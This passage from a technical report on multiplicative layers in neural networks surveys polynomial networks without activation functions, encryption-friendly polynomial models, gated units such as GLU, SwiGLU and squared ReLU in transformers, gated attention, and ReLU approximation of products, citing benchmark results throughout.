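$$(x+x^2) + (x+x^2)^2 = x + 2x^2 + 2x^3 + x^4.$$

An unconstrained polynomial of degree four could have any four coefficients on these terms. Stacking layers therefore lets the network represent some polynomials of degree $2^L$, but it cannot represent most of them unless it is extremely wide.

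Practical networks reach high degrees by stacking polynomials of modest degree. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, put the highest degree of a single polynomial in earlier work at about 15. A polynomial version of ResNet18, a standard residual network for images, stacks eight quadratic blocks to reach degree 256.

### Keeping the numbers under control

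Doubling the input of a degree-32 polynomial multiplies its top-degree term by $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. The same change only doubles the output of a ReLU network without biases, regardless of its depth.

Five stacked blocks of the form $x + x^2$ show how abrupt the change can be. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.18 and 0.82, but an input of 1 gives about 3.3 million, and an input of 2 gives about 10.7 trillion. The slope also grows rapidly, reaching about 60 million at an input of 1, so a training step that suits an example with small values can be far too large for an example with larger ones.

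Training can start safely if the products are small, because close to zero the higher powers almost vanish and the network behaves like a linear one. *Normalization* is used to keep the products from growing too large as the weights change. It subtracts an average from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalization calculates these two statistics over many training images and fixes them when training ends. Instance normalization and layer normalization recalculate them for each image.

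A high degree can also cause overfitting. The first Π-nets became less accurate when Chrysos and colleagues raised the degree of each block from two towards five. They suspected overfitting, since eight blocks of degree three already make a polynomial of degree 6,561.

Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*, looked for a combination of measures that would make such networks train well. Their R-PolyNets start with weights close to zero and use a mixture of batch and instance normalization. During training, the method also blanks out random patches of the intermediate features and softens the target labels to discourage fully confident predictions. Between blocks, max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

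Normalization made a large difference. The new method of choosing starting weights mattered less, at least once the other measures were in place. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, networks using it reached 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 76.5 to 76.7 percent for four standard methods.

Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, added a further control. Each block computes

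$$y = x + \sigma(\lambda)f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ contains the products and $\lambda$ is a learned number. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. It starts at about 0.5 or lower and is smaller for later layers within each group. After training it is a constant, which a program can merge into the neighbouring weights.

The multiplier's starting value matters more than the logistic function. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary learned multiplier that started at 1, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points. When they kept their design's starting values but removed the logistic function, it fell by 0.5 points. Their method can train networks of almost 200 layers, whereas earlier polynomial networks were shallower and wider. For the smallest version of their network, a deep, narrow design was 1.5 points more accurate than a wide one with the same number of weights.

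### Accuracy on images

Experiments with the early Π-nets showed that products could largely replace activation functions. Chrysos and colleagues found that ResNet18 scored 94.5 percent on CIFAR-10 with its activation functions and 39.1 percent without them. Adding products to the version without activation functions brought its score close to the original. In the 2023 comparison, a Π-net without activation functions scored 90.7 percent on CIFAR-10 but was still about eight points behind ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

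ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. The following table compares networks without activation functions (left) with conventional networks (right). Accuracy is the share of images for which the class the network ranks highest is correct.

| Without activation functions | Weights | Accuracy | With activation functions | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
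| Π-net (2020 design) | 12.4M | 65.3% | ResNet18 | 11.7M | 69.8% |
| R-PolyNet (2023) | 12.4M | 70.2% | ResNet18 | 11.7M | 69.8% |
| MONet-S (2024) | 32.9M | 81.3% | CycleMLP-T | 28.8M | 81.3% |
| DTTN, largest version (2025) | 36M | 82.4% | ConvFormer-S36 | 40M | 84.1% |
| CPolyNeXt-S (2026) | 26M | 83.9% | ConvFormer-S18 | 27M | 83.0% |
| APolyNeXt-L (2026) | 57M | 85.2% | CAFormer-M36 | 56M | 85.2% |

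Hybrid networks, which combine products with activation functions, belong in a separate category. A hybrid Π-net with 12.0 million weights scored 70.7 percent, so activation functions added more than five points in the original design but only half a point by 2023. The best-known ImageNet result of the 2020 work also comes from a hybrid, which uses a hyperbolic tangent to limit its second-degree terms. It reduced the error of ResNet50 from 23.6 to 22.9 percent, but the stored model was 37 percent larger.

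In 2023, Chrysos and colleagues compared a heavily regularized polynomial network, R-PolyNet, with a ResNet18 that did not have the same regularization. This mismatch probably matters most on STL-10, a small dataset where overfitting is a serious problem. R-PolyNet scored 82.8 percent on it, ResNet18 74.1 percent and the original Π-net 56.3 percent. A denser variant, D-PolyNet, multiplies the outputs of earlier polynomials into later ones, which raises the maximum degree from 256 to 588. It matched R-PolyNet on the small datasets with about 40 percent fewer weights, but had only 8 percent fewer on ImageNet.

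In 2024 the field moved from convolutions to patches. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, introduced MONet, whose basic layer is

$$Y = C\big[(AX)\odot(BDX) + AX\big].$$

$X$ holds the image patches as columns, and $D$ reduces each patch to a short vector before $B$ expands it again. The second factor therefore has low rank, which reduces the number of weights. Each block contains two of these layers, so it multiplies the degree by four. With more than ten blocks, the nominal degree exceeds a million. MONet shifts some channels to neighbouring patches, a linear operation that lets patches influence each other.

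Cheng and colleagues tested how much the products contribute by replacing product layers with additive ones in a network without activation functions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the full network, with two product layers in each block, scored 82.9 percent. The score fell to 67.6 percent when one layer in each block was replaced and to 55.1 percent when both were.

Nie followed in 2025 with DTTN, a stack of quadratic blocks in which one branch combines information from neighbouring positions before mixing channels and the other mixes channels first. It performed better than MONet but still worse than conventional networks of similar size.

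The PolyNeXt networks of Wang and colleagues closed that gap. They kept the general layout of two conventional networks, ConvFormer and CAFormer, but replaced the nonlinear parts. Each block of the convolutional version, CPolyNeXt, multiplies the outputs of two branches, one covering a wide area of the image and the other a small one. APolyNeXt also uses *attention*, in which each position takes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on dot products between learned vectors. Attention normally applies an exponential to these dot products, but APolyNeXt scales them, adds 1, and raises the result to the fourth power.

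CPolyNeXt-S leads ConvFormer-S18 by 0.9 points, but it needs about 23 percent more arithmetic per image and runs more slowly. At the largest size, CPolyNeXt leads its convolutional counterpart by 0.4 points with slightly less arithmetic, and APolyNeXt ties with CAFormer. The networks also did well on other tests. On labeling every pixel of a scene, CPolyNeXt-S scored 50.6 on the standard measure of overlap, against 48.6 for ConvFormer-S18.

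### Whether activation functions can go

Until recently, researchers usually kept activation functions in polynomial networks. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Π-nets work without them but perform best with them. A Π-net with ReLU is a *piecewise polynomial*, with different polynomials in different regions of its input space. Wu and colleagues write that ReLU is usually necessary for better performance. In their 2025 survey of elementwise products, Chrysos and colleagues say that practitioners often place activation functions between the products to stabilize training.

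If polynomial networks need activation functions mainly for stability, other ways of stabilizing them should make these functions unnecessary. The PolyNeXt experiments support this. Adding GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when applied to one factor of each convolutional product, by 0.6 points when applied to both factors, and by 1.0 point when applied after the product.

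Wang and colleagues explain these losses by the way gradients pass through a product. The derivative of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, so the gradient reaching each branch is scaled by the other branch's value. GELU is almost flat for negative inputs and blocks much of this gradient. This explanation is plausible, but the losses may have a simpler cause. Wang and colleagues had tuned the design and training for the version without GELU, and an untuned change to a well-tuned network often lowers its score by a few tenths of a point.

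Wang and colleagues ran a better test by replacing the convolution and attention modules of CAFormer-S18, a network designed for activation functions, with polynomial ones. They kept the original training settings, amount of arithmetic and number of weights. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that activation functions are not essential for recognizing images.

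However, a network without activation functions is not necessarily a polynomial network. Max pooling is not a polynomial operation, and neither are layer normalization and instance normalization, which divide by a standard deviation that depends on the current image. R-PolyNets use max pooling and instance normalization, and the versions of MONet and PolyNeXt in the table use layer normalization. Polynomial attention also divides by the sum of its weights.

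These operations contribute some nonlinearity. When Wang and colleagues replaced the products in the smallest CPolyNeXt with sums, accuracy fell by 22.3 points, from 80.2 to about 58 percent, which is still far higher than would be expected from a linear classifier on ImageNet. Layer normalization is the most obvious nonlinear operation left in that network.

There is therefore good evidence that image recognition networks can do without activation functions, as long as they keep normalization. Wang and colleagues leave language modelling to future work.

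Layer normalization also makes the network harder to analyze, because the network is no longer a true polynomial and so has no polynomial coefficients to work out. With batch normalization, an analyst can in principle multiply out the weights to get every coefficient, although a polynomial of degree 256 in thousands of pixels has far too many to list. Cheng and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of readable coefficients, on a much smaller problem. They trained a polynomial model on 100 points from a simulation of predator and prey populations, and it recovered the prey equation $dx/dt = 1.56x - 1.12xy$ as $1.56x - 1.12001xy$. This was an ideal case because the true equation was a quadratic polynomial.

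### Computing on encrypted data

A network must be entirely polynomial to work with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a server compute with data it can't read. For example, a hospital could encrypt a scan and send it to a company, which would run its network on the encrypted data and return an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital could decrypt.

The encryption schemes used for this purpose support addition and multiplication. *Peregrine* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one such scheme, CKKS, in its experiments, with 32,768 numbers packed into each encrypted object. CKKS can add or multiply two of these lists entry by entry in a single operation, so it supports the elementwise product directly, but not ReLU, which requires a comparison with zero.

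Each encrypted object can also go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server must refresh it by *bootstrapping*, which takes a lot of computation. The length of the longest chain of multiplications, called the *multiplicative depth*, therefore matters most. Repeated squaring computes $x^{32}$ with a chain of only five multiplications. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) notes that the accuracy and efficiency of encrypted networks depend strongly on the degree and this depth.

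Most work in this area starts with a conventional network and replaces each activation function with a polynomial. A high-degree polynomial can approximate ReLU closely, so the network may need no retraining. But Ling and colleagues cite a method that needed degree 637 to avoid a large loss of accuracy. Evaluating a polynomial of that degree requires at least ten successive multiplications in every activation layer, compared with two for degree four.

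Low-degree polynomials are accurate only over a short range. The replacement for ReLU that Ling and colleagues use is approximately

$$0.150 + 0.5x + 0.299x^2 - 0.0166x^4.$$

The polynomial gives 2.08 at $x = 2$ and almost exactly zero at $x = -3$, so it is a reasonable substitute for ReLU between −3 and 3. At $x = 6$, where ReLU gives 6, the polynomial gives −7.6, and at $x = 10$ it gives about −131. One value outside the range can spoil the computation in all later layers, which is why deep networks with such replacements are difficult to train.

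Ling and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each channel to the range from −3 to 3, applying the polynomial, and then reversing the rescaling. The scaling factors are constant after training. They also replace max pooling with average pooling and then fine-tune the whole network for a few epochs.

On CIFAR-10, the converted networks were as accurate as the originals. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.8 to 67.8 percent for ResNet18 and from 71.9 to 70.1 percent for MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. Networks that locate objects in photographs lost between 2.1 and 3.0 points on the main accuracy measure. Encrypted arithmetic is slow, and running MobileNetV2 on encrypted data took 11,259 seconds, or just over three hours, on a single processor thread. Parallel hardware would reduce this time considerably.

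The loss of accuracy may depend on the type of network. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026), which presents a method for automatically selecting polynomial activation functions, reports that attention-based networks keep more of their accuracy than convolutional ones, and that convolutional networks lose more accuracy as the task becomes harder.

The alternative is to train a polynomial network from the beginning. For this purpose, Wang and colleagues replaced layer normalization in PolyNeXt with a form of batch normalization, so that only additions and multiplications remain after training:

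| Network | Weights | With layer normalization | Additions and multiplications only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPolyNeXt-T | 6.4M | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| APolyNeXt-T | 6.5M | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 26M | 83.9% | 82.7% |

The best earlier result for a network of this kind was 77.7 percent, from a version of MONet with 10.3 million weights. CPolyNeXt-S reaches 82.7 percent, 0.3 points below ConvFormer-S18, which has activation functions. The attention version lost more accuracy than the convolutional one, apparently the opposite of the pattern in *AutoPoly-HE*, but the two experiments changed different things. Wang and colleagues changed the type of normalization in networks that already had no activation functions. They attribute the attention version's larger loss to replacing the sum of the attention weights with a fixed average.

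Wang and colleagues have not yet run these networks on encrypted data. Great depth helped accuracy, but on encrypted data it lengthens the chain of multiplications and requires more bootstrapping. Fixed normalization also protects less against unusual images. If an image produces values well outside the range seen in training, the constants no longer bring them back into that range, and later products amplify the excess.

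## Gated linear units and their variants

Wang and colleagues left language modelling to future work, but most language models already multiply signals in gated layers. In these layers, a *gate*, a signal that depends on the input, scales each of several weighted sums. Gates first became common in the recurrent networks of the 1990s.

### Gates for memory and depth

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. During training, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a derivative at every step. If that derivative is 0.9, less than 0.003 percent of the signal remains after 100 steps. Because of this *vanishing gradient* problem, the network learns almost nothing about events that far back.

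Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, avoided it with a memory cell whose state $c_t$ changes only by addition. In modern notation,

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot n_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $n_t$ is the new content at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the cell's output. The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are logistic functions of weighted sums, so their entries are between 0 and 1. Along the direct path, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is exactly 1, and the error signal passes back unchanged however many steps there are. The gates learn when to let signals into and out of this path.

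The original cell had no way to erase its state. The encyclopedia article *Long short-term memory* credits Felix Gers with adding a forget gate in 1999, which multiplies $c_{t-1}$ by a factor $f_t$. The derivative is then $f_t$, so a forget gate of 0.99 still preserves 37 percent of the signal after 100 steps.

Depth causes the same problem as time, because the error signal also passes through every layer. *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015) applies gates to this case in *highway networks*, whose layers compute

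$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + C(x) \odot x.$$

$H$ is an ordinary layer, the transform gate $T$ controls how much of $H$'s output to use, and the carry gate $C$ controls how much of the input to copy. Plain networks became much harder to train as they got deeper, while highway networks with up to 100 layers still trained well. The original design sets $C = 1 - T$, as *Small-footprint Deep Neural Networks with Highway Connections for Speech Recognition* (2015) explains. Fixing both gates at 1 gives the residual block from the previous sections.

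### Gated convolutions

In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), Dauphin, Fan and colleagues kept the output gate but dropped the recurrence. Their network predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, so it can process all positions of a text at once. They named its basic layer the *gated linear unit*, or GLU.

For one channel, let $a = v \cdot x$ be the value, an ordinary weighted sum, and let $b = u \cdot x$ be the weighted sum that controls the gate. The unit computes

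$$h = a\,\sigma(b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial a} = \sigma(b), \qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial b} = a\,\sigma(b)\big(1-\sigma(b)\big).$$

The derivative with respect to the value contains the gate but no derivative of a squashing function, so the gradient passes through the value projection at full strength when the gate is fully open.

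An earlier unit for images, closer to the LSTM, also squashed the value and computed $\tanh(a)\,\sigma(b)$. Its derivative with respect to the value is

$$\big(1-\tanh^2 a\big)\,\sigma(b).$$

At $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, this derivative is 0.0087, while the GLU's is 0.88, about 100 times as large. The tanh is nearly flat at 3, so it blocks most of the gradient even though the gate is open.

However, each gate on the GLU's path scales the gradient, so ten half-open gates in a row shrink it by a factor of about 1,000. Dauphin and colleagues also added residual connections, which provide a path around the gates.

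*Perplexity*, a measure of language model performance, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct next word. A perplexity of 40 is equivalent to guessing among 40 equally likely words. On the Google Billion Word dataset, a gated convolutional network reached a perplexity of 38.1, while a comparable LSTM reached 39.8. A more compact version processed a single text about 20 times as fast as an LSTM of similar accuracy.

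Comparisons with other units supported the argument about gradients. Networks with GLUs or ReLU learned much faster than networks with gated or ungated tanh units. Adding a gate to tanh also helped greatly, so the gate has some value apart from the gradient path. After 100 hours of training on the Google data, networks with GLUs reached a perplexity about 5 points lower than networks with ReLU.

Dauphin and colleagues also removed the logistic function, which leaves the *bilinear layer*, a plain product of two weighted sums. A stack of linear layers had a perplexity of 115, the bilinear network reached 61, and the GLU network was about 20 points lower than that, so the product alone provided nearly three quarters of the GLU network's improvement over the linear network.

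### Five gate functions

In this report's notation, a gated layer computes

$$W\big(g(Ux) \odot Vx\big),$$

with gate projection $U$, value projection $V$, output projection $W$ and gate function $g$. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared five choices of $g$. Two are the logistic function of the original GLU and the identity function of the bilinear layer. ReGLU uses ReLU, and GEGLU uses GELU, which is $z\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. SwiGLU uses SiLU, also known as Swish, which is $z\sigma(z)$.

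The simplest channel has gate weights (1, 0) and value weights (0, 1), so its gate depends only on $x_1$ and its value is $x_2$. The following table gives its output for two inputs that differ only in the sign of $x_1$.

| Layer | $g(z)$ | Output at (2, 3) | Output at (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | $\sigma(z)$ | 0.8808 × 3 = 2.64 | 0.1192 × 3 = 0.36 |
| Bilinear | $z$ | 2 × 3 = 6 | −2 × 3 = −6 |
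| ReGLU | $\max(0, z)$ | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| GEGLU | $z\Phi(z)$ | 1.9545 × 3 = 5.86 | −0.0455 × 3 = −0.14 |
| SwiGLU | $z\sigma(z)$ | 1.7616 × 3 = 5.28 | −0.2384 × 3 = −0.72 |

The bilinear channel is $x_1x_2$. ReGLU equals this product when the gate's sum is positive and zero otherwise, and GEGLU and SwiGLU are smooth versions of ReGLU. The original GLU behaves differently for large inputs because its gate never exceeds 1. At (20, 30) it gives about 30, while the other four layers give about 600.

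### Shazeer's experiment

Shazeer tested these layers in a *transformer*, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It alternates attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The standard feed-forward layer is an additive network with one hidden layer, $W_2\,\varphi(W_1x)$.

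A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two. If tokens are vectors of length $d$ and the hidden width is $m$, the standard layer has $2dm$ weights and the gated layer has $3dm$. The gated layer might do better just because it has 50 percent more weights, so Shazeer cut its width by a third to make the comparison fair. With $d$ = 768, the standard layer had 3,072 hidden units and the gated layers had 2,048, and each had 4,718,592 weights. This also keeps the amount of arithmetic equal. Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, notes that real models often round the width to a number that suits the hardware.

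The model was the base version of Google's T5, with 12 layers that read the input and 12 that write the output. It learned to fill in missing segments of web text over 524,288 training steps. Shazeer then trained it further on a mixture of language tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages. Log-perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

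| Feed-forward layer | Held-out log-perplexity | SuperGLUE average | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 72.98 | 83.09 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 72.40 | 83.25 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 73.66 | 83.53 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 74.56 | 83.42 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 73.96 | 83.55 |

All five gated layers had lower log-perplexity than all three standard ones. GEGLU's perplexity was about 4 percent lower than ReLU's. GELU and SiLU did no better than ReLU in the standard layer, so a smoother activation function can't explain the gain. The bilinear layer, which has no gate nonlinearity, achieved about two thirds of GEGLU's improvement over ReLU and beat the original GLU.

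The finer ranking is less certain because each full-length result comes from one run. Across four shorter runs of each layer, the standard deviation was 0.003 to 0.010, at least as large as the gap between GEGLU and SwiGLU. The downstream scores are noisier. In earlier experiments with T5, their standard deviation between runs was about 0.4 points on SuperGLUE and 0.3 on SQuAD. The gated layers' lead on SuperGLUE is therefore fairly convincing, but most of the differences on SQuAD are not.

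Shazeer did not explain the improvement, attributing it, "as all else, to divine benevolence." Researchers have since proposed several explanations. For example, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that gating mainly speeds up training, and *CP-MLPs* shows that separate gate and value weights can represent some functions with fewer units.

### Squared ReLU and other later tests

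*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a similar ranking for models with 223 million weights each. The final loss was 1.865 with ReLU, 1.834 with GLU, 1.832 with ReGLU and 1.807 with GEGLU. GELU and SiLU without a gate again made almost no difference. On a set of questions without accompanying passages, however, ReGLU scored lower than ReLU, at 22.0 compared with 24.6.

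A more serious competitor came from an automated search. So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, let an evolutionary algorithm modify the program that defines a transformer, and tested about 25,000 candidates. The most effective change was to square the output of ReLU. This is equivalent to a ReGLU layer whose gate and value projections are the same, because

$$\max(0,z)\cdot z = \max(0,z)^2.$$

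A squared-ReLU layer needs only two matrices, so it keeps its full width. In experiments by So and colleagues, it did better than both ReGLU and SwiGLU.

In tests of models with about a billion weights, *ReLU² Wins* (2024) found SwiGLU the most accurate, with ReGLU 0.2 percent behind and squared ReLU within 1 percent. The paper still recommends squared ReLU, because so many hidden units output zero that a program could skip an estimated 56 percent of the model's arithmetic.

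SwiGLU did better in the largest comparison. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) trained models of six sizes at Nvidia, from 1 billion to 30 billion weights, with the same number of weights and operations for both layers. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, and its advantage in training loss grew from 0.4 percent in the smallest models to 1.0 percent in the largest. SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent more slowly, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that it would speed up training by 15 to 20 percent overall. Unlike most language models, these models rescale their weight and activation vectors to length one.

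Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, found the opposite in much smaller models. These were *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small feed-forward layers, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Ge trained each model three times. Squared ReLU reduced average perplexity compared with SwiGLU, by 1.9 percent at 75 million weights and 2.3 percent at 152 million. Layers that combined both kinds of unit did slightly better than either alone at both sizes, though the best mixture varied.

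These effects are similar in size to Nvidia's, since a 1 percent difference in loss for Nvidia's largest model corresponds to about 1.5 percent in perplexity. In Ge's test, the mixed layer's advantage increased when the experts became wider, which suggests that the cause is not small experts losing a third of their width to a gate. The scale of training is a more likely reason. Ge's models were trained on 24 to 35 tokens for each weight active on a token, and Nvidia's on about 320 to 420. SwiGLU's growing advantage in Nvidia's results fits this explanation, but no experiment has varied the amount of training separately.

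Ge also compared the half-and-half mixture with SwiGLU in 11 other configurations, which had 137 million to 1.03 billion weights and longer training. The mixture did better in all of them, by 0.3 to 1.7 percent, though with only one run each. Ge did not test squared ReLU alone in these configurations, so the results don't show whether it would still beat SwiGLU.

The exact shape of the gate function seems to matter less than whether there is one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaces SiLU, which keeps growing for large positive sums, with a function that falls back towards zero. It reports almost identical training in models with 9 million and 30 million weights, both tiny by current standards.

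### Which layers current models use

SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated layer in language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which gives the open-weight model families Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Google's open Gemma models use a GELU gate instead (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). The main exception among recent models is Nvidia's Nemotron-3, which uses squared ReLU. Loshchilov and Ginsburg used squared ReLU in most of their experiments only to match Nemotron-3, and they recommend SwiGLU for their own models.

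Many mixture-of-experts models use a SwiGLU layer for each expert. The layer's gate scales individual hidden units, while the model's router selects which experts process each token. Researchers also describe routing as gating, and Raschka warns against confusing it with the SwiGLU gate.

SwiGLU's widespread use is weak evidence that it is the best choice. Llama-style models combine it with changes to normalization and positional encoding, so comparing them with older models can't isolate its effect.

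### Gates on attention

Gates can also improve attention layers. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In an attention layer, several *heads* each compute a weighted average of value vectors from the current and earlier tokens, and an output matrix then combines the heads. The best variant multiplies each head's result $Y$ by a gate just before the output matrix:

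$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X\Theta),$$

where $X$ holds the vectors that enter the attention layer and $\Theta$ is a new weight matrix.

The main experiments used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Change to the attention layer | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| 16 additional heads (201 million weights) | 5.953 | 58.5 |
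| Separate gate for every entry (201 million weights) | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One gate per head (1.6 million weights) | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Adding a SiLU signal instead of multiplying | 5.821 | 60.1 |
| Normalizing each head's result, with no gate | 5.847 | 60.2 |

The extra weights can't explain the improvement, since one gate per head adds very few and works almost as well. Qiu and colleagues give two other reasons. One is that an ordinary attention layer has no nonlinearity between the value and output matrices, so in each head the two are equivalent to a single low-rank matrix. A gate between them breaks this equivalence. Normalization also breaks it, and alone provides about two thirds of the reduction in perplexity, so much of the benefit does not depend on a learned gate.

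The other reason is that the gates are mostly closed, with an average value of 0.12. When Qiu and colleagues restricted them to values between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose to 5.900.

Closed gates also reduce the *attention sink*, a side effect of attention. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and models often put the surplus on the first token. A gate can instead shrink the head's output directly. The first token received 46.7 percent of all attention in the ungated model and 4.8 percent in the gated one.

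Gated models were also less affected by higher learning rates. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion weights, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. Gated models performed better on long texts too. Qiu and colleagues extended the context length of two models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text abilities, and the ungated one scored 31.7.

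### Gating as a general pattern

Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, treat gating, attention and hypernetworks as versions of the same operation. A *hypernetwork* is a network that produces the weights of another network. In the simplest case, a signal $z$ mixes several fixed matrices into one, which then acts on $x$:

$$y = \Big(\sum_k z_kM_k\Big)x.$$

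Each output is a sum of products $z_kx_j$, and the matrices $M_k$ together form a third-order coefficient tensor. A gated layer is a restricted case in which the gates multiply the rows of the value matrix $V$, so the input can rescale each row but not change its direction. In attention, a dot product of two input-dependent vectors sets the weight on a third.

*Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them* also shows that such layers strictly enlarge the class of functions a network can represent exactly, though a finite ReLU network can still approximate a product.

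Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, write even ordinary activation functions as a signal $z$ multiplied by a gate computed from the same signal. SiLU is $z$ times $\sigma(z)$, and ReLU is $z$ times a switch that is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. GELU is approximately $z\,\sigma(1.702z)$.

In these terms, what a GLU adds to a standard layer is that a separate weighted sum controls the gate. A SwiGLU channel combines both kinds of gating, because with gate sum $b$ and value $a$ it computes

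$$\sigma(b)\cdot b\cdot a.$$

This is the bilinear product $ba$, multiplied by a logistic gate that reads one of its factors.

*Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) derives gated layers from attention. In a standard feed-forward layer, each hidden unit takes the dot product of the input with a fixed weight vector, much as attention compares a query with a key. If the query and the key both depend on the input, the unit's score becomes a quadratic form $x^\top B_jx$, with a separate matrix $B_j$ for each unit. For the 2,048 units in Shazeer's gated layers, these matrices would contain about 1.2 billion parameters. If each $B_j$ is a single outer product, the score becomes $(q_j \cdot x)(k_j \cdot x)$, which needs only about 3.1 million parameters across all the units.

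Breslow then compares applying the activation function to the whole product with applying it to one factor. If it acts on the whole product, exchanging $q_j$ and $k_j$ has no effect, and neither does doubling one and halving the other. A gated layer applies it to only one factor, which breaks the exchange symmetry. In the table of channels above, ReGLU gives 0 at (−2, 3), but with gate and value exchanged it would give 3 × (−2) = −6. SiLU and GELU also break the scaling symmetry. For example, doubling the gate weights and halving the value weights changes SwiGLU's output at (2, 3) from 5.28 to 5.89.

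The connection to attention is fairly loose, since attention compares different tokens and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Breslow calls the account interpretive and makes no testable predictions, but suggests that breaking these symmetries may help explain why gated layers work well. In Shazeer's experiment, the bilinear layer, which has both symmetries, did worse than ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU but better than the original GLU, which has neither.

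## Which functions gated layers represent with fewer units

Gated layers may outperform additive ones because they need fewer units to represent certain functions. The clearest example is the product $x_1x_2$, which one bilinear unit computes exactly but a ReLU network can only approximate.

### Approximating a product with ReLU

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that a deep ReLU network can do this with few units. The construction starts with $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and uses the tent-shaped function

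$$g(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12) + 2\max(0,x-1),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$ and then falls back to 0. Each further layer applies $g$ to the previous layer's result, which doubles the number of peaks. If $g_s$ is the result after $s$ layers, then

$$f_m(x) = x - \frac{g_1(x)}{4} - \frac{g_2(x)}{4^2} - \dots - \frac{g_m(x)}{4^m}$$

joins $2^m+1$ evenly spaced points on the curve $x^2$ with straight lines. Its error is at most $1/4^{m+1}$. At $x = 0.3$, for example, the first three layers give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The approximation is 0.15 after one layer, 0.10 after two and 0.09375 after three, and the true value is 0.09.

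Three such squares give the product, because

$$xy = \tfrac12\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big).$$

The designer of a ReLU network that approximates a product of inputs has to fix the range of those inputs in advance. The network has only finitely many linear pieces, so its slope stops changing once the inputs are large enough, and its error then grows without limit.

The construction depends on depth. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version with at most five units per layer, which needs nine hidden layers, or at most 45 units, to approximate $x^2$ to within $10^{-6}$. A single hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units produces at most $n+1$ straight pieces. A piece covering an interval of length $\ell$ differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ at some point, so the same accuracy takes at least 353 units.

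Yarotsky proves a similar limit for every smooth nonlinear target. With $H$ hidden layers and error $\varepsilon$, the number of units must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1/(2H)}$. This is because a network with $U$ units has at most $(2U)^H$ linear pieces along any line through the input space, and the target curves away from the longest of them. The bound is weaker for deeper networks, so the result is in favour of depth, like the depth-efficiency theorem for tensor networks. But the feed-forward layer of a transformer has only one hidden layer, so with $n$ ReLU units its error can't fall faster than $n^{-2}$.

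### A faster rate for gated layers

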